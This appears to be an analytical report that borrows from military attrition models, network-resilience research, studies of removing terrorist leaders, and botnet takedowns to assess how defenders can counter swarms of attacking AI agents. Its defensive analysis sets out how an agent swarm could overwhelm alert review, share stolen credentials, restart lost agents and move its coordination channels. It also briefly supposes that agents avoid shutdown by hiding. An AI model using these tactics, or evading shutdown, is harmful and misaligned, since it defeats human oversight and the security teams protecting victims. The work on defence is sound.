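*Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* concludes from data on several air campaigns that air combat does not follow the square law, and that attack and defence obey different rules. Lanchester had expected the law to suit air fleets, because aircraft can attack from above and below as well as from every side. The law also fits land battles badly. Hughes attributes this to defenders' use of terrain and to gunfire that pins soldiers down without killing them. He thinks the law suits naval gunnery better, since there is no high ground at sea.

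One simulation of drone swarms gave a result between the square law and the linear law. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) had one swarm fly at a valuable target while another tried to intercept it, and worked out how many defenders were needed to stop the attack. That number rose in direct proportion to the number of attackers, but only as roughly the 0.6 power of the attackers' rate of fire. The exponent would be 0.5 under the square law and 1 under the linear law. At 0.6, doubling the number of attackers raises the number of defenders needed by as much as multiplying the attackers' rate of fire by about 3.2. Clark and colleagues stress that this is a property of their simulation, which they did not check against real drones. Behaviour also mattered. In one run, 40 attackers beat 40 defenders with identical weapons, helped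 by a rule that made them fly around the defenders, who had no such rule.

### When losses don't last

Lanchester's equations assume that a soldier who is out of action stays out and is not replaced. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) lists the absence of reinforcements among the classical model's simplifications. The assumption roughly holds for an army over an afternoon, but disabled AI agents may be restarted or replaced within a minute.

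Suppose a security team shuts down ten agents an hour and the operator never replaces them. A swarm of 100 agents is gone after 10 hours, having done 500 agent-hours of work. A swarm of 200 lasts 20 hours and does 2,000 agent-hours. Doubling the swarm quadruples the work, just as making each agent four times as fast would. This matches the square law, even though the agents never harm the team. The extra agents do their own work and also keep the team busy, so the others last longer.

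If the operator restarts each agent as soon as the team stops it, the swarm of 100 stays at 100, does 1,000 agent-hours of work in the first ten hours and continues. Shutting down agents one at a time achieves almost nothing. If the team can block all the agents in one action, the swarm of 200 survives no longer than the swarm of 100.

Lanchester also recognised that a large force gains little where it cannot bring its weapons to bear. He quoted Macaulay's lines about three men stopping a thousand in a narrow path. A rate limit can have a similar effect in software. If a login service accepts ten attempts a second in total, 1,000 agents can make no more attempts than 100 can. The limit may also keep out real users, and it does not stop agents that try another way in.

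### Hughes's salvo model

Gunfire wears down a fleet gradually, while missiles arrive together and may settle a battle at once. This is the first of three laws of salvo warfare by Jeffrey Cares, an American naval officer, which appear in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching Combat's Equations* (1991). He describes salvos as pulses of combat power rather than continuous attrition.

Hughes had built the model that Cares was summarising. Let A ships each fire α accurate missiles at B enemy ships. Each enemy ship can shoot down z missiles, and it takes w hits to put one out of action. Then:

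enemy ships out of action = (αA − zB) / w

If the defence can shoot down more missiles than arrive, the loss is zero. For the subtraction, which is the important step, Hughes assumed that the defence stops every missile until it is saturated, and that every further accurate missile hits.

For example, four ships that can each shoot down four missiles can together stop 16. If an attacker fires 20 missiles, four get through. If it fires 40, 24 get through, so doubling the salvo produces six times as many hits. A defence that stopped 80 per cent of incoming missiles would also let through four of 20, but only eight of 40. An average interception rate, such as the one for Ukraine's air defences, can't be used to tell which kind of defence produced it, so it is a poor guide to what a larger attack would do.

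Surprise has a similarly large effect. Hughes allowed for it by multiplying the defence by an alertness factor between zero and one. If the four ships are only half alert, they stop eight missiles, and 12 of the 20 get through, three times as many as before.

The basic equation divides the missiles evenly among the ships, but Hughes noted that an attacker might do better by concentrating them. If each of the four ships can stop four missiles but can protect only itself, a salvo of 16 spread evenly scores no hits, while the same salvo aimed at one ship scores 12. Companies that depend on each other but defend themselves separately are in much the same position. Their combined capacity doesn't protect them if an attacker can overwhelm a single supplier.

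Poor coordination can waste a large attack. Cares compared the salvo model with 275 battles in a naval wargame, in which ships fired 1,900 missiles. Hughes reports that the results differed from the model largely because ships fired at targets that others had already chosen and fired bigger salvos than they needed to. Likewise, agents that can't see each other's work are likely to repeat it, so the number of agents in an attack overstates the number of different attacks.

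### Saturation as a queue of alerts

The number of alerts a security team can review is something like a missile defence's capacity. Suppose four analysts each review four alerts an hour, for a total of 16. If 20 alerts arrive each hour, the backlog grows by four an hour and reaches 32 after an eight-hour shift, when the newest alert will wait two hours. If 40 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 24 an hour and reaches 192 by the end of the shift, when the newest alert will wait 12 hours.

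Unlike a missile hit, an unreviewed alert does no harm by itself. The harm depends on whether the intruder finishes before someone reviews it. Suppose an agent needs an hour after setting off an alert to copy the files it wants, and the analysts review 16 alerts an hour in order of arrival. If 20 alerts arrive an hour, the wait for review reaches one hour after four hours. If 40 arrive an hour, it does so after 40 minutes. The analysts stay just as busy after that, but they review each later intrusion only once the files have been copied. If they took the newest alerts first, they could still review 16 of every 40 in time, but they would never look at many of the rest.

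Delays build up even when average arrivals are below capacity, because alerts come in bunches. In the simplest textbook queue, which has one reviewer and random arrivals, the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is one hour divided by the spare capacity per hour. If the whole team is treated as one reviewer who can handle 16 alerts an hour, the average is seven and a half minutes when eight alerts arrive each hour and a full hour when 15 do. A team that looks efficient because it is fully occupied on a quiet day can therefore absorb almost no increase in alerts.

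The steepness of saturation also helps the defender. If 40 alerts arrive an hour, software that correctly dismisses half of them cuts the growth of the backlog from 24 an hour to four, and dismissing three in five stops the growth. The software must be accurate, though, because an attacker will look for the kind of alert it dismisses.

The salvo model also assumes a fixed number of units, which doesn't hold for agents. Ships carry a limited number of missiles, so a defence that survives the salvo has time to recover. Similarly, if analysts can clear 16 alerts an hour and 40 arrive in one hour, 24 are left over, and the analysts clear them in four hours if the rate then drops to ten. But an operator with enough computing power and accounts can keep the rate at 40, so the backlog never clears. The defence can grow too. A company can run more copies of a reviewing program far sooner than it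 can train another analyst, so a saturation point calculated from today's staff may be out of date by the time of the attack.

### A thousand tries at a small chance

Even a defence that is never saturated may fail if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

As an illustration, if p is 0.001, a single agent fails 99.9 per cent of the time. With 1,000 agents making one attempt each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. About 693 agents are enough for an even chance, and 3,000 bring it to 95 per cent. A defender who cuts p to a tenth of its value forces the operator to use about ten times as many agents for the same result. Because this defence works by requiring more attempts, it is nearly worthless unless attempts cost the operator money.

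The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts by copies of one model are not. Suppose that half of all targets can withstand every copy, and that each attempt on the rest has a 0.002 chance of success. The average chance per attempt is still 0.001, but the chance that 1,000 agents break into a target picked at random is now half of 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or 43 per cent. Because the copies' failures are correlated, adding more copies can never raise that chance above 50 per cent.

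An operator can raise the ceiling by mixing models. The last column of the table shows the result if half of the agents run a second model that also fails on half of all targets, independently of the first. All the figures are illustrative.

| Agents attacking one target | Independent attempts | Copies of one model | Two models, half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 9.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% | 53% |
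| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 75% |

The three columns are almost the same for 100 agents, so a small trial would barely reveal a shared weakness that matters a lot in a large attack.

Correlated failure protects a defender only from an operator who wants that particular target. If the operator sends each of the 1,000 agents to a different target, and the targets' weaknesses are unrelated, the chance of at least one success returns to 63 per cent. A model's blind spots hinder a criminal who will rob anyone very little, but may greatly hinder a state that wants one specific port.

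Defenders can also stop attempts from being independent by learning from failures. Suppose each failed attempt has a 1 per cent chance of alerting a defender, who then shuts out every agent. If the agents try one after another, each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding and about a 1 per cent chance of exposing the attack, so the agents succeed about 9 per cent of the time, however many there are. But if all 1,000 try at the same moment, before anyone can respond, their chance of success is 63 per cent again. Slowing attempts down therefore helps even when it stops none of them, because it gives the defender time to learn.

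### Sharing what one agent finds

The calculation so far assumes that the agents act independently and do not share successful methods. On average, one of the 1,000 gets in. If the first to succeed tells the others how, the chance that at least one agent gets in is still 63 per cent, but the other 999 can then follow.

Sharing matters more when an intrusion takes several steps. Suppose, again for illustration, that an attack has three steps and that an agent has a one in ten chance of managing each. Working alone, it completes all three with probability 0.001, as before. If the agents share, each step needs only one success, after which everyone moves on to the next step. Then:

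chance that the swarm finishes = (1 − 0.9ⁿ)³

Ten agents finish 28 per cent of the time if they share, and one per cent of the time if they work separately. Thirty agents that share finish 88 per cent of the time, more often than 1,000 working separately.

Clark and colleagues found a comparable change in simulated underwater searches. Each of four to 20 vehicles scanned a strip of seabed, and random accidents destroyed some of them. Without communication, a lost vehicle's data disappeared with it, which in one example cut the area covered to 66 per cent. With communication, neighbours kept copies of the data and took over the missing vehicle's strip. Enlarging a swarm without communication by a fixed multiple did not reproduce the results with communication. The same is plausible for AI agents, since a password that one agent has shared is still useful after a defender shuts that agent down.

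The arithmetic gives an upper limit on the benefit because it assumes that messages are accurate and add no overhead, and that whatever works for one agent works for all. *SwarmLeak* suggests that real swarms may gain much less. A defender can also make the last assumption false by using credentials that expire within minutes or work only from one device. Such a credential is of little use to the other 999 agents, even if the defender never finds the channel they use to share it.

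### Networks with hubs

Another group of models can be used to study how to cut that channel. They represent a network as nodes joined by links and show what happens as nodes are removed. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, the links were spread fairly evenly. The other was scale-free, meaning that most nodes had only a few links and a small number of hubs had very many. A network grows this way if new nodes are more likely to connect to nodes that already have many links.

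They removed nodes either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured the average number of steps on the shortest path between two remaining nodes. When five per cent of the scale-free network's nodes failed at random, this distance did not change, because nearly all the lost nodes had few connections. When the best-connected five per cent were removed, the distance doubled. The network broke into small fragments once it had lost about 18 per cent of its nodes, all of them hubs. The even network broke up at about 28 per cent, and it made little difference whether the losses were random or targeted, because it had no hubs.

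Real networks were even more fragile. On a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes, removing 2.5 per cent of the nodes at random had no effect, but removing the 2.5 per cent with the most connections more than tripled the distance between nodes. The network broke apart when about three per cent of the most connected nodes were gone.

The apparent lesson for someone fighting a network, to find and remove the hubs, assumes a stable network in which the survivors do nothing about their losses. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review of the field, acknowledges that robustness almost always has a dynamic side but leaves it out.

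### Networks that rebuild

Surviving nodes can repair the damage with little information, and none about the state of the whole network. In *Simple and efficient self-healing strategy for damaged complex networks*, Gallos and Fefferman (2015) gave every node the same rule. A node that had lost at least half its neighbours made one new link to a random surviving node that had been at most two steps away in the original network. The method worked because only one or two missing nodes usually separate the fragments of a broken network.

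They tried the rule on a map of 332 American airports. After they removed the 66 best-connected airports, the largest connected group among the remaining 266 contained 30. After they applied the rule at each surviving airport, the largest group contained 235. The repaired network also relied less on hubs, so a later attacker would have fewer obvious targets.

*The topology of covert conflict*, by Nagaraja and Anderson, models the contest as repeated rounds. In each round of their simulation, the attacker destroyed the best-connected nodes of a 400-node network, which then recruited the same number of new ones. Recruitment alone delayed the network's collapse only from two rounds to three or four. The network lasted about a dozen rounds when threatened hubs split themselves into rings of nodes that shared their connections, and it held together when they split into cliques, in which every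 member has a link to every other.

Cliques are small versions of Arquilla and Ronfeldt's all-channel network, so this result supports their view that such networks are hard to break. But the attacker did better against cliques by removing the nodes that lay on the largest share of paths between others, even if those nodes had few links. In the model, the attacker had a complete map of the network, which few defenders will ever have.

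Nagaraja and Anderson also assumed that the halves of a split network could never find each other again. This might well be true of conspirators who know only their own contacts, but AI agents could all carry the address of a reserve meeting place in their instructions, and then no pattern of removals would separate them for long. Whether removing leaders weakens human networks has to be judged from real operations, but the models suggest that it should work less well on networks that can rebuild this fast.

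### One shared channel

A swarm may have no hubs among its members. If 1,000 agents coordinate through one message board, the network is a star with the board at the centre. Destroying any 50 agents leaves the other 950 connected, so ranking agents by importance, as hub-removal strategies require, would be wasted effort. Destroying the board disconnects all the agents at once.

The board is a single point of failure only while the agents cannot move to another. If they can, the useful measure becomes the time they take to move relative to the time the defender takes to find them, rather than the share of nodes removed. For example, if the defender needs an hour to find and close each board and the agents need one minute to set up the next, the agents are in contact with one another 98 per cent of the time. To cut that to 50 per cent, the defender would have to close each board within a minute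 of its opening or make moving take an hour.

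## Operations against human networks and the removal of leaders

American special operations forces in Iraq fought a network that kept replacing its losses, and they tried to win by removing members faster than new ones could take over. General Stanley McChrystal took command of the force, Task Force 714, in 2003. The task force's main enemy became al-Qaeda in Iraq, which had bomb-making, financial, communications and combat groups spread across the country.

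### Becoming a network

McChrystal and his fellow commanders first drew the enemy on a whiteboard as if it were an army, with Abu Musab al-Zarqawi at the top and tiers of lieutenants and foot soldiers below. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Learning From Al Qaeda*, the drawing made less sense the more they learned, because a member's position depended on his reputation and connections rather than his rank.

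Arquilla and Ronfeldt argued that whoever masters the network form of organisation gains the advantage, so they advised fighting networks with networks. By 2006 this advice had become an official slogan. Brigadier General Mark Kimmitt told foreign journalists that February, "It takes a network to defeat a network" (*U.S. Must Network to Defeat al Qaeda, Kimmitt Says*, 2006). McChrystal reached the same view from experience, and says in Big Think's *Taliban Great Networkers* that "we had to become a network ourselves".

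In practice this meant sharing information widely and letting junior people act on it. McChrystal sent liaison officers to other commands and agencies and brought intelligence staff from several of them together in one place. By 2007, according to the Modern War Institute's *Rapid and Radical Adaptation in Counterinsurgency*, thousands of people at up to 72 sites were joining a daily video meeting. Raiding teams no longer had to wait for senior officers to make every decision.

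The slogan is a little misleading, because the task force kept its commander and its ranks. Al-Qaeda in Iraq was not a pure network either. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, cites documents showing that it had developed a bureaucracy. The main thing the Americans took from the network idea was the fast exchange of information between units that used to keep it to themselves.

### Find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse, disseminate

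The task force worked in a cycle of six steps. Finding meant identifying a person worth pursuing, and fixing meant working out where he would be at a given time. The finish was the raid that captured or killed him. Soldiers then exploited what the raid produced, such as phones, papers and prisoners' answers. Analysts studied this material for what it revealed about other members of the network and disseminated the results to anyone who could act on them, which gave the teams their next targets.

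Before the war, such units carried out a few very secret raids, each after long preparation. McChrystal explains, in a passage quoted by the blog Isegoria, that this approach no longer worked against an enemy they had to dismantle. The task force made 18 raids in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006, or about ten a night, according to *The Irreducible Minimum* (Shultz 2018), a study based largely on interviews with the task force's commanders.

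Speed mattered partly because information goes out of date. Once a man's friends hear that he is in prison, they change their phones and move house. Speed also mattered because the network was recruiting. If each raid removes one manager and his successor needs two months to learn the job, then at 18 raids a month about 36 jobs are empty or in a beginner's hands at any time. At 300 raids a month the figure is about 600, if the network has that many managers.

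McChrystal targeted these middle managers more than the top leaders. He also gave up on what the theory of hub removal would recommend, which is identifying the one member whose loss would do the most damage. He told Shultz that such precision was "a fool's mission", because his staff did not know enough about any part of the network when they started on it. They preferred to hit managers as they found them, so that the replacements would be younger and less experienced. Admiral William McRaven, his deputy, described measuring how long a bomb-making group took to recover from a raid, then raiding it again once it had recovered.

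That measurement would be just as useful to someone fighting a swarm of AI agents, but the result might be discouraging. If a replacement agent needs one minute to start work, 300 removals a month leave jobs empty for a total of five hours. The replacement is also no less experienced than the agent it replaces.

### What the raids achieved

Violence in Iraq fell from nearly 1,800 incidents a week in the summer of 2007 to fewer than 200 by the end of 2009, according to Shultz. The commanders he interviewed believed their raids had broken up much of al-Qaeda in Iraq, and they cited prisoners and intercepted messages as well as their own impressions.

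The timing makes it hard to say how much the raids contributed to the fall in violence. They had reached 300 a month by August 2006, but violence kept rising for most of another year. It fell after 30,000 more American troops arrived and tens of thousands of Sunni tribesmen changed sides. In Anbar, a western province where the tribes had turned against al-Qaeda, attacks dropped from 450 in the first week of 2007 to fewer than 100 a week in July. The raids may have made it safer for the tribes to switch, or the tribes may have told the Americans whom to raid, so the effects of the raids and the tribes' switch are probably impossible to separate.

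The success did not last. General Raymond Odierno, the American commander in Iraq, called the level of violence that a badly weakened group can still keep up the "irreducible minimum". In 2010 Iraqi and American forces killed or captured 26 insurgent leaders, including the top two. The survivors chose a new leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and recruited among Sunnis whom the government had alienated. American forces left in 2011. In 2014 the group, now calling itself the Islamic State, routed 30,000 soldiers and 30,000 federal police around Mosul in six days.

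Critics of this kind of campaign argue that it removes people faster than it removes their reasons for fighting. McChrystal largely agreed, and warned that the group could return until somebody dealt with the political causes of the war. On the Irregular Warfare Podcast's *Leadership Targeting and Drones* (2024), the researcher Asfandyar Mir suggests managing such threats rather than expecting to defeat them. Killings can also provoke revenge. Jordan directly attributes four bus bombings that killed more than fifty people to the assassination of Yahya Ayyash, Hamas's chief bomb-maker.

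A swarm of agents has no grievance that a raid could worsen, but its operator will still have a motive after a defender has shut down every agent.

### The official doctrine

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Threat Networks* (2016) sets out the American military's approach. In this doctrine, a network's nodes can be people, places or objects, and they form cells, each with a function such as finance, training or communications. A network usually forms when a catalyst motivates people, an audience is receptive to it, and the surroundings let them organise.

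Planners first decide what condition they want the network to be in, then whom or what to target. They trace the effect of each action from the node to the network and then to the wider situation. The doctrine defines these effects modestly. To "destroy" a force is to make it unable to fight until it is reconstituted. The doctrine's example of a "defeat" is the battle of Fallujah in late 2004, which broke the insurgents in that city while the rest of their network kept fighting elsewhere.

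The doctrine describes four ways to attack a network: cutting off its money, recruits and supplies; removing its leaders; splitting it by removing key nodes; and countering the messages that attract new members. According to the doctrine, removing a single leader has historically had only short-term effects on adaptive networks, and a leader is often more useful for finding the other members.

This suggests that removing a node involves a trade-off. The network has to make new contacts to repair itself, which exposes more of it to anyone watching, but the watchers can also lose the information that the node was unknowingly providing. The same is likely true of AI agents, since a replacement agent has to contact the others or read their shared files before it can help.

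### Three studies of leadership removal

Political scientists have tried to measure what happens when a group loses its leader. Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) found that removing leaders did not work, but Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) and Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012) found that it did. In the table, Jordan's sample size comes from News Anarchist (2026), and her percentages come from The Dish's *Cutting The Head Off The Snake* (2011).

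| | Jordan | Johnston | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 298 incidents of leadership targeting, 1945–2004 | 118 attempts to remove top leaders, from a sample of 90 counterinsurgency campaigns, 1975–2003 | 207 terrorist groups with 204 removals of top leaders, 1970–2008 |
| Comparison | Groups that lost a leader with groups that did not | Successful attempts with failed ones | Groups that had lost a leader with groups that had not |
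| Outcome | Whether the group collapsed | Whether the campaign ended that year, and whether the government won | How long the group lasted |
| Estimate | 53% collapsed, against 70% of the others | An end was 27 percentage points likelier, and a government victory 32 | Groups were 3.6 to 6.7 times likelier to end |

Jordan's comparison could make removing leaders look counterproductive even if it had no effect. A group that falls apart within months gives the government little chance to find its leader, so many short-lived groups end up among those that never lost one. Price avoids this problem by counting a group as having lost its leader only from the year it happened. He also leaves out very minor groups, generally requiring at least four attacks, one of them fatal.

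Price's method doesn't account for the possibility that governments may catch the leaders of groups that are already failing. Informers come forward when they think a group will lose, so a leader's capture may result from the group's decline rather than cause it.

Johnston answers this best by comparing successful and failed attempts to remove leaders, reasoning that luck often decides the outcome. In 1916, for example, agents working for the American army poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who drank at least half of it and became only slightly ill. Of the 118 attempts he studied, 46 removed the leader. The successes and failures took place in broadly similar countries and terrain, although the successes tended to be in countries with larger populations.

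Successful and failed attempts differed in more than luck. Raids succeeded 64 per cent of the time and bombs 29 per cent, and a government that can raid a rebel leader's camp may already be winning. But Johnston's estimates barely changed when he controlled for the type of attempt. They are still imprecise, since his standard error implies that removing the leader raised the chance of a campaign ending that year by between 12 and 43 percentage points. His finding that violence also fell is weaker, because it appeared only after he added control variables.

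### Why they disagree

The three studies measure different things. Jordan, reviewing the other two, notes that Johnston's data can include insurgent groups that do not attack civilians, while most terrorism databases exclude them. She also thinks that counting only top leaders may bias results towards finding that removing leaders works. Measuring whether a campaign ends is also different from measuring whether a group dissolves, since fighting can stop while the organisation survives.

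Price and Jordan also disagree about how long to wait for an effect. Price criticises Jordan for asking whether a group collapsed within two years, a test he thinks no single policy could be expected to pass. Jordan replies that only about 30 per cent of the groups in Price's data that lost their leaders ended within two years, and that a collapse ten years later probably had other causes. But Price's estimate doesn't depend entirely on late collapses, because he found an effect even when he assumed it lasted only one year.

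The age of a group seems to matter a lot. In Price's data, losing a leader in its first year made a group almost nine times more likely to end, but the effect was about half as large after ten years and may have disappeared after twenty. Jordan also found that older groups are more likely to survive. Johnston's results suggest instead that the effect may be larger in older campaigns, but he used only one cutoff, at ten years.

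The explanations are more useful than the averages for thinking about AI agents. Price argues that removing a leader works only if the leader matters and is hard to replace. He thinks terrorist groups meet both conditions because they depend on charisma and secrecy. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path guerrillas in Peru, had prepared no successor, and the group declined sharply after his capture in 1992. Drug cartels are also violent and secret, but the money keeps attracting new bosses. The cocaine trade continued after Colombian and American forces killed the trafficker Pablo Escobar in 1993.

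Jordan explains survival in a similar way. In *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* she argues that older and larger groups develop bureaucracies with clear rules of succession, and that support from the surrounding community also helps them survive. Her later book draws on more than 1,000 leader removals across 180 groups, and according to the Texas National Security Review (2021) it adds ideology as a third factor.

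Price and Jordan disagree about how most terrorist groups work, but both expect removing a leader to fail when a successor is ready. A coordinating agent whose plan is in a shared file probably has many successors ready, so in this respect a swarm looks more like a cartel than like the Shining Path.

None of this directly evaluates the campaign in Iraq, because McChrystal mostly removed middle managers. Johnston left them out of his study, arguing that outsiders can't reliably tell who holds which rank in a secret organisation.

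### Supplies, informants, distrust and a way out

Some researchers think there are better targets than leaders. An article in War on the Rocks argues that most of the evidence favours dismantling a group's supply lines and denying it outside support. The group then has to find substitutes, which takes time and may expose it. The method depends on substitutes being scarce. That scarcity has little to do with human psychology, and researchers can test for it in software by studying botnet takedowns.

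Cutting the links between people is different, because a secret group can find a new courier more easily than its members can learn to trust him. They can't safely accept instructions from a stranger, so each broken link may take months to rebuild.

Governments also persuade or pressure members to inform. Italian police dismantled the remains of the Red Brigades, a left-wing terrorist group, using information from its captured leaders. This method depends on the captive knowing something valuable and wanting something in return, such as a shorter sentence.

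Fear of informers can damage a group as much as the informers themselves. Abu Nidal, who led a Palestinian terrorist group, had 170 of his followers killed in one night because he suspected them of treachery. Price takes that figure from the memoirs of Duane Clarridge, a CIA officer, so it may not be exact. A security service can encourage such suspicions with a rumour or a forged letter if members cannot quickly check who is loyal.

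A government can also offer fighters a way out. The tribesmen who changed sides in Iraq, known as the Sons of Iraq, eventually numbered more than 90,000. The government had planned to reward them with jobs in the security services, but fewer than 10,000 got one. Shultz cites a report from October 2010 that hundreds of them appeared to have joined the insurgents. Such an offer works only on people who want something other than victory, and only while the government keeps its promises.

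Deterrence by punishment relies on fear. Johnston suggests that killing a leader may discourage recruits by showing how much the government knows. The evidence that death deters better than prison is mixed. Price found that killing and capturing leaders both shortened a group's life, with no clear difference between them. Johnston found killing somewhat more effective. Deterrence can be weak when the rewards are high enough, as they are for the cartels.

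### The assumptions about people

Each of these methods depends on facts about human beings that may not hold for software. The table lists six of these facts as claims that investigators could check after an attack, with a first judgement, on general grounds, of whether each holds for software.

| Assumption | Methods that rely on it | What to check in a swarm | First judgement for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
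| Leaders are scarce | Leadership removal | How soon another agent takes over a lost coordinator's work | Doubtful, since any copy has the same abilities |
| Trust takes time | Cutting links, spreading distrust | Whether agents accept messages from unknown senders, and whether they notice forgeries | Doubtful for cutting links, but forgery may work well |
| Recruits need training | Fast, repeated raids | Whether a new agent works as well as the one it replaced | Doubtful, if the swarm stores what it has learned |
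| Members fear death or prison | Deterrence, a way out | Whether the threat of shutdown changes what agents do | Doubtful for agents, but reasonable for operators |
| Captives know things | Informants, the "exploit" step | How much a seized agent's files reveal about the others | Plausible, and perhaps truer than of people |
| People tire | Constant pressure | Whether the swarm's work slows before its budget runs out | Doubtful for agents, but operators tire |

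The table oversimplifies the scarcity of leaders. A new copy of a coordinator has all the old one's skill but may know nothing about the operation. Copying the model can't restore the plan, the task list and the stolen passwords if they existed only in the lost agent's working memory, but the swarm loses very little if they were in a shared file. The damage therefore depends on where the swarm keeps its information, and the loss of coordinators in the July 2026 intrusion provides some evidence about where that is.

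Agents can check digital signatures in an instant, so a well-designed swarm could admit new members without the months of acquaintance a terrorist cell needs before it trusts a recruit. In a badly designed swarm, agents might act on anything written in their shared file. An intelligence service usually has to deceive people one at a time, but because agents' failures can be correlated, one forged instruction could mislead a whole swarm.

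AI agents probably have nothing like fear that a defender could use. An agent might avoid shutdown to finish its task, but this gives it a reason to hide rather than stop, and another copy can finish the task anyway. Threats and offers have to reach the agents' operators, and whether they deter those operators depends on whether anyone can identify them.

Capturing agents may be the most promising option. A seized server may hold an agent's complete instructions, its messages to other agents and the passwords it was using, all in plain text, whereas a prisoner can lie, forget or refuse to talk, and secret groups keep their cells apart so that he has little to reveal. The defender must still reach the server before the operator wipes it, and use its contents before the swarm changes its passwords. McChrystal's teams had to hurry for the same reason, but the people they were pursuing needed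 hours or days to react.

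## Botnet takedowns and the supply of servers, accounts and models

Botnets fall between a terrorist network and a swarm of AI agents. Their members are machines, which can't be deterred by prison and don't need training, but their operators are people the police can arrest. Removing the machines one at a time doesn't work, because an operator who loses a hijacked computer can infect another. Police and security companies have therefore learned to attack whatever all the machines depend on.

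### How defenders stop a botnet

A hijacked computer, or bot, does nothing for its operator until it receives orders. In a centrally controlled botnet, every bot contacts a server that the operator controls, usually by looking up a web domain written into its software. Anyone who takes over the domain or the server can cut all the bots off from the operator at once. In a peer-to-peer botnet, each bot keeps a list of other bots and they pass orders to one another, so there is no central server to seize.

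Seizing servers and domains quickly cuts off a centrally commanded botnet from its operators but leaves the malware on victims' machines. Defenders therefore often redirect the bots to their own server, a technique called sinkholing. The bots' connections reveal which IP addresses have infected machines, so internet providers can tell those customers to clean them. Arrests take longer and are often impossible because many operators live in countries that won't extradite them.

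Defenders can redirect even a peer-to-peer botnet, though it takes much more work. They generally feed the bots false peer lists until each bot's list contains only machines that the defenders run. The Sality botnet operated from at least 2003 until 31 August 2026, and Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, attributes its longevity to its peer-to-peer design. At its peak, it had up to a million machines (The Brussels Times, 2026, *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices*). The final operation cut off more than 15,000 computers, and a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike described it as the most complex takedown the company had conducted (Martin, 2026, *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*).

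False lists might also work on AI agents that don't check digital signatures.

### Three takedowns and what came back

GameOver Zeus was a peer-to-peer botnet that stole banking passwords and used them to send victims' money abroad. In *Deputy Attorney General James Cole Delivers Remarks at Press Conference* (2014), Cole put American losses at more than $100 million. Defenders took over the botnet on 30 May 2014, according to the Shadowserver Foundation. They redirected the bots to a substitute server under a court order. Prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running the botnet, but he stayed free. By July, internet providers and victims had cut the number of infected computers by 31 per cent, according to the Justice Department. The rest still had the malicious software, but the criminals could no longer reach them.

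On 10 July researchers at Dell SecureWorks saw spam carrying a new version of GameOver Zeus. Each bot calculated 1,000 possible domain names a day and tried them until one answered, so the operator needed to register only one of them. This replaced the old version's peer-to-peer system. The criminals spread the new version through another botnet, Cutwail, because the defenders still controlled the old network.

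Emotet was a botnet whose operators infected computers and sold other criminals access to them. It ran on several hundred servers with different functions, according to Dark Reading's *Intl. Law Enforcement Operation Disrupts Emotet Botnet*. In January 2021 investigators from eight countries took control of the servers. ASIS's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* describes how they replaced the malicious software on the servers with files that stopped infected computers from communicating with the botnet. Ukrainian police arrested two people. Emotet returned in November 2021, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of it on computers TrickBot already controlled.

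The best-measured recent case is Aisuru, which hijacks devices such as video recorders and routers and uses them to flood websites with traffic. On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Aisuru and three related botnets. The four had together infected more than three million devices, according to the Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* reports that the botnet's operators ordered about 1,559 attacks a day in the three weeks before the takedown. The number fell to zero overnight, then averaged 521 a day after the botnet returned.

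| | GameOver Zeus | Emotet | Aisuru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Peer-to-peer | Central | Central |
| Size before | 500,000 to 1 million computers | 1.6 million computers over nine and a half months | Part of a group with over 3 million devices |
| Time until it returned | 41 days | About ten months | 27 days at most |
| Size after | 12,353 addresses seen in three weeks | About 130,000 computers by March 2022 | A third as many attacks a day |

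The figures after each takedown are rough. The GameOver Zeus figure comes from five sinkholes, which detected only some of the bots (Help Net Security's *New Gameover Zeus variant steadily rebuilds downed botnet*). Researchers at the network company Lumen made the later Emotet count. Bitsight resumed tracking Aisuru only when it found a new version of the software, so the operators may have restarted earlier. But as far as anyone could measure, each botnet came back much smaller.

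Aisuru's operators tried to rebuild quickly. In the week of 24 March they put up 123 new command addresses, but for months after the botnet returned they used only about one a week. Their newer software finds its command server through the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger copied across thousands of computers, so there is no company that a court can order to delete the entry. A version of the related botnet Kimwolf does the same, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*. It isn't clear who made that version, and it had been active since February, before the takedown, so the change may be a precaution rather than a response to the seizure.

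### How long a takedown lasts

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu and colleagues, 2025) measured how takedowns affected a related trade, websites that flood a target with traffic for anyone who pays. Police seized dozens of these sites in December 2022, and more than half returned, typically within a day. But the returning sites had lost 80 to 90 per cent of their visitors, and the number of attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent. That effect lasted about six weeks at most, and a second wave of seizures in 2023 had very little effect.

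The sites could replace their domains in a day but could not replace their customers as fast. Emotet and GameOver Zeus likewise had new software before they had many new victims. The effect of a takedown seems to last until the operators replace whatever takes longest to replace, which in these cases was customers or infected machines.

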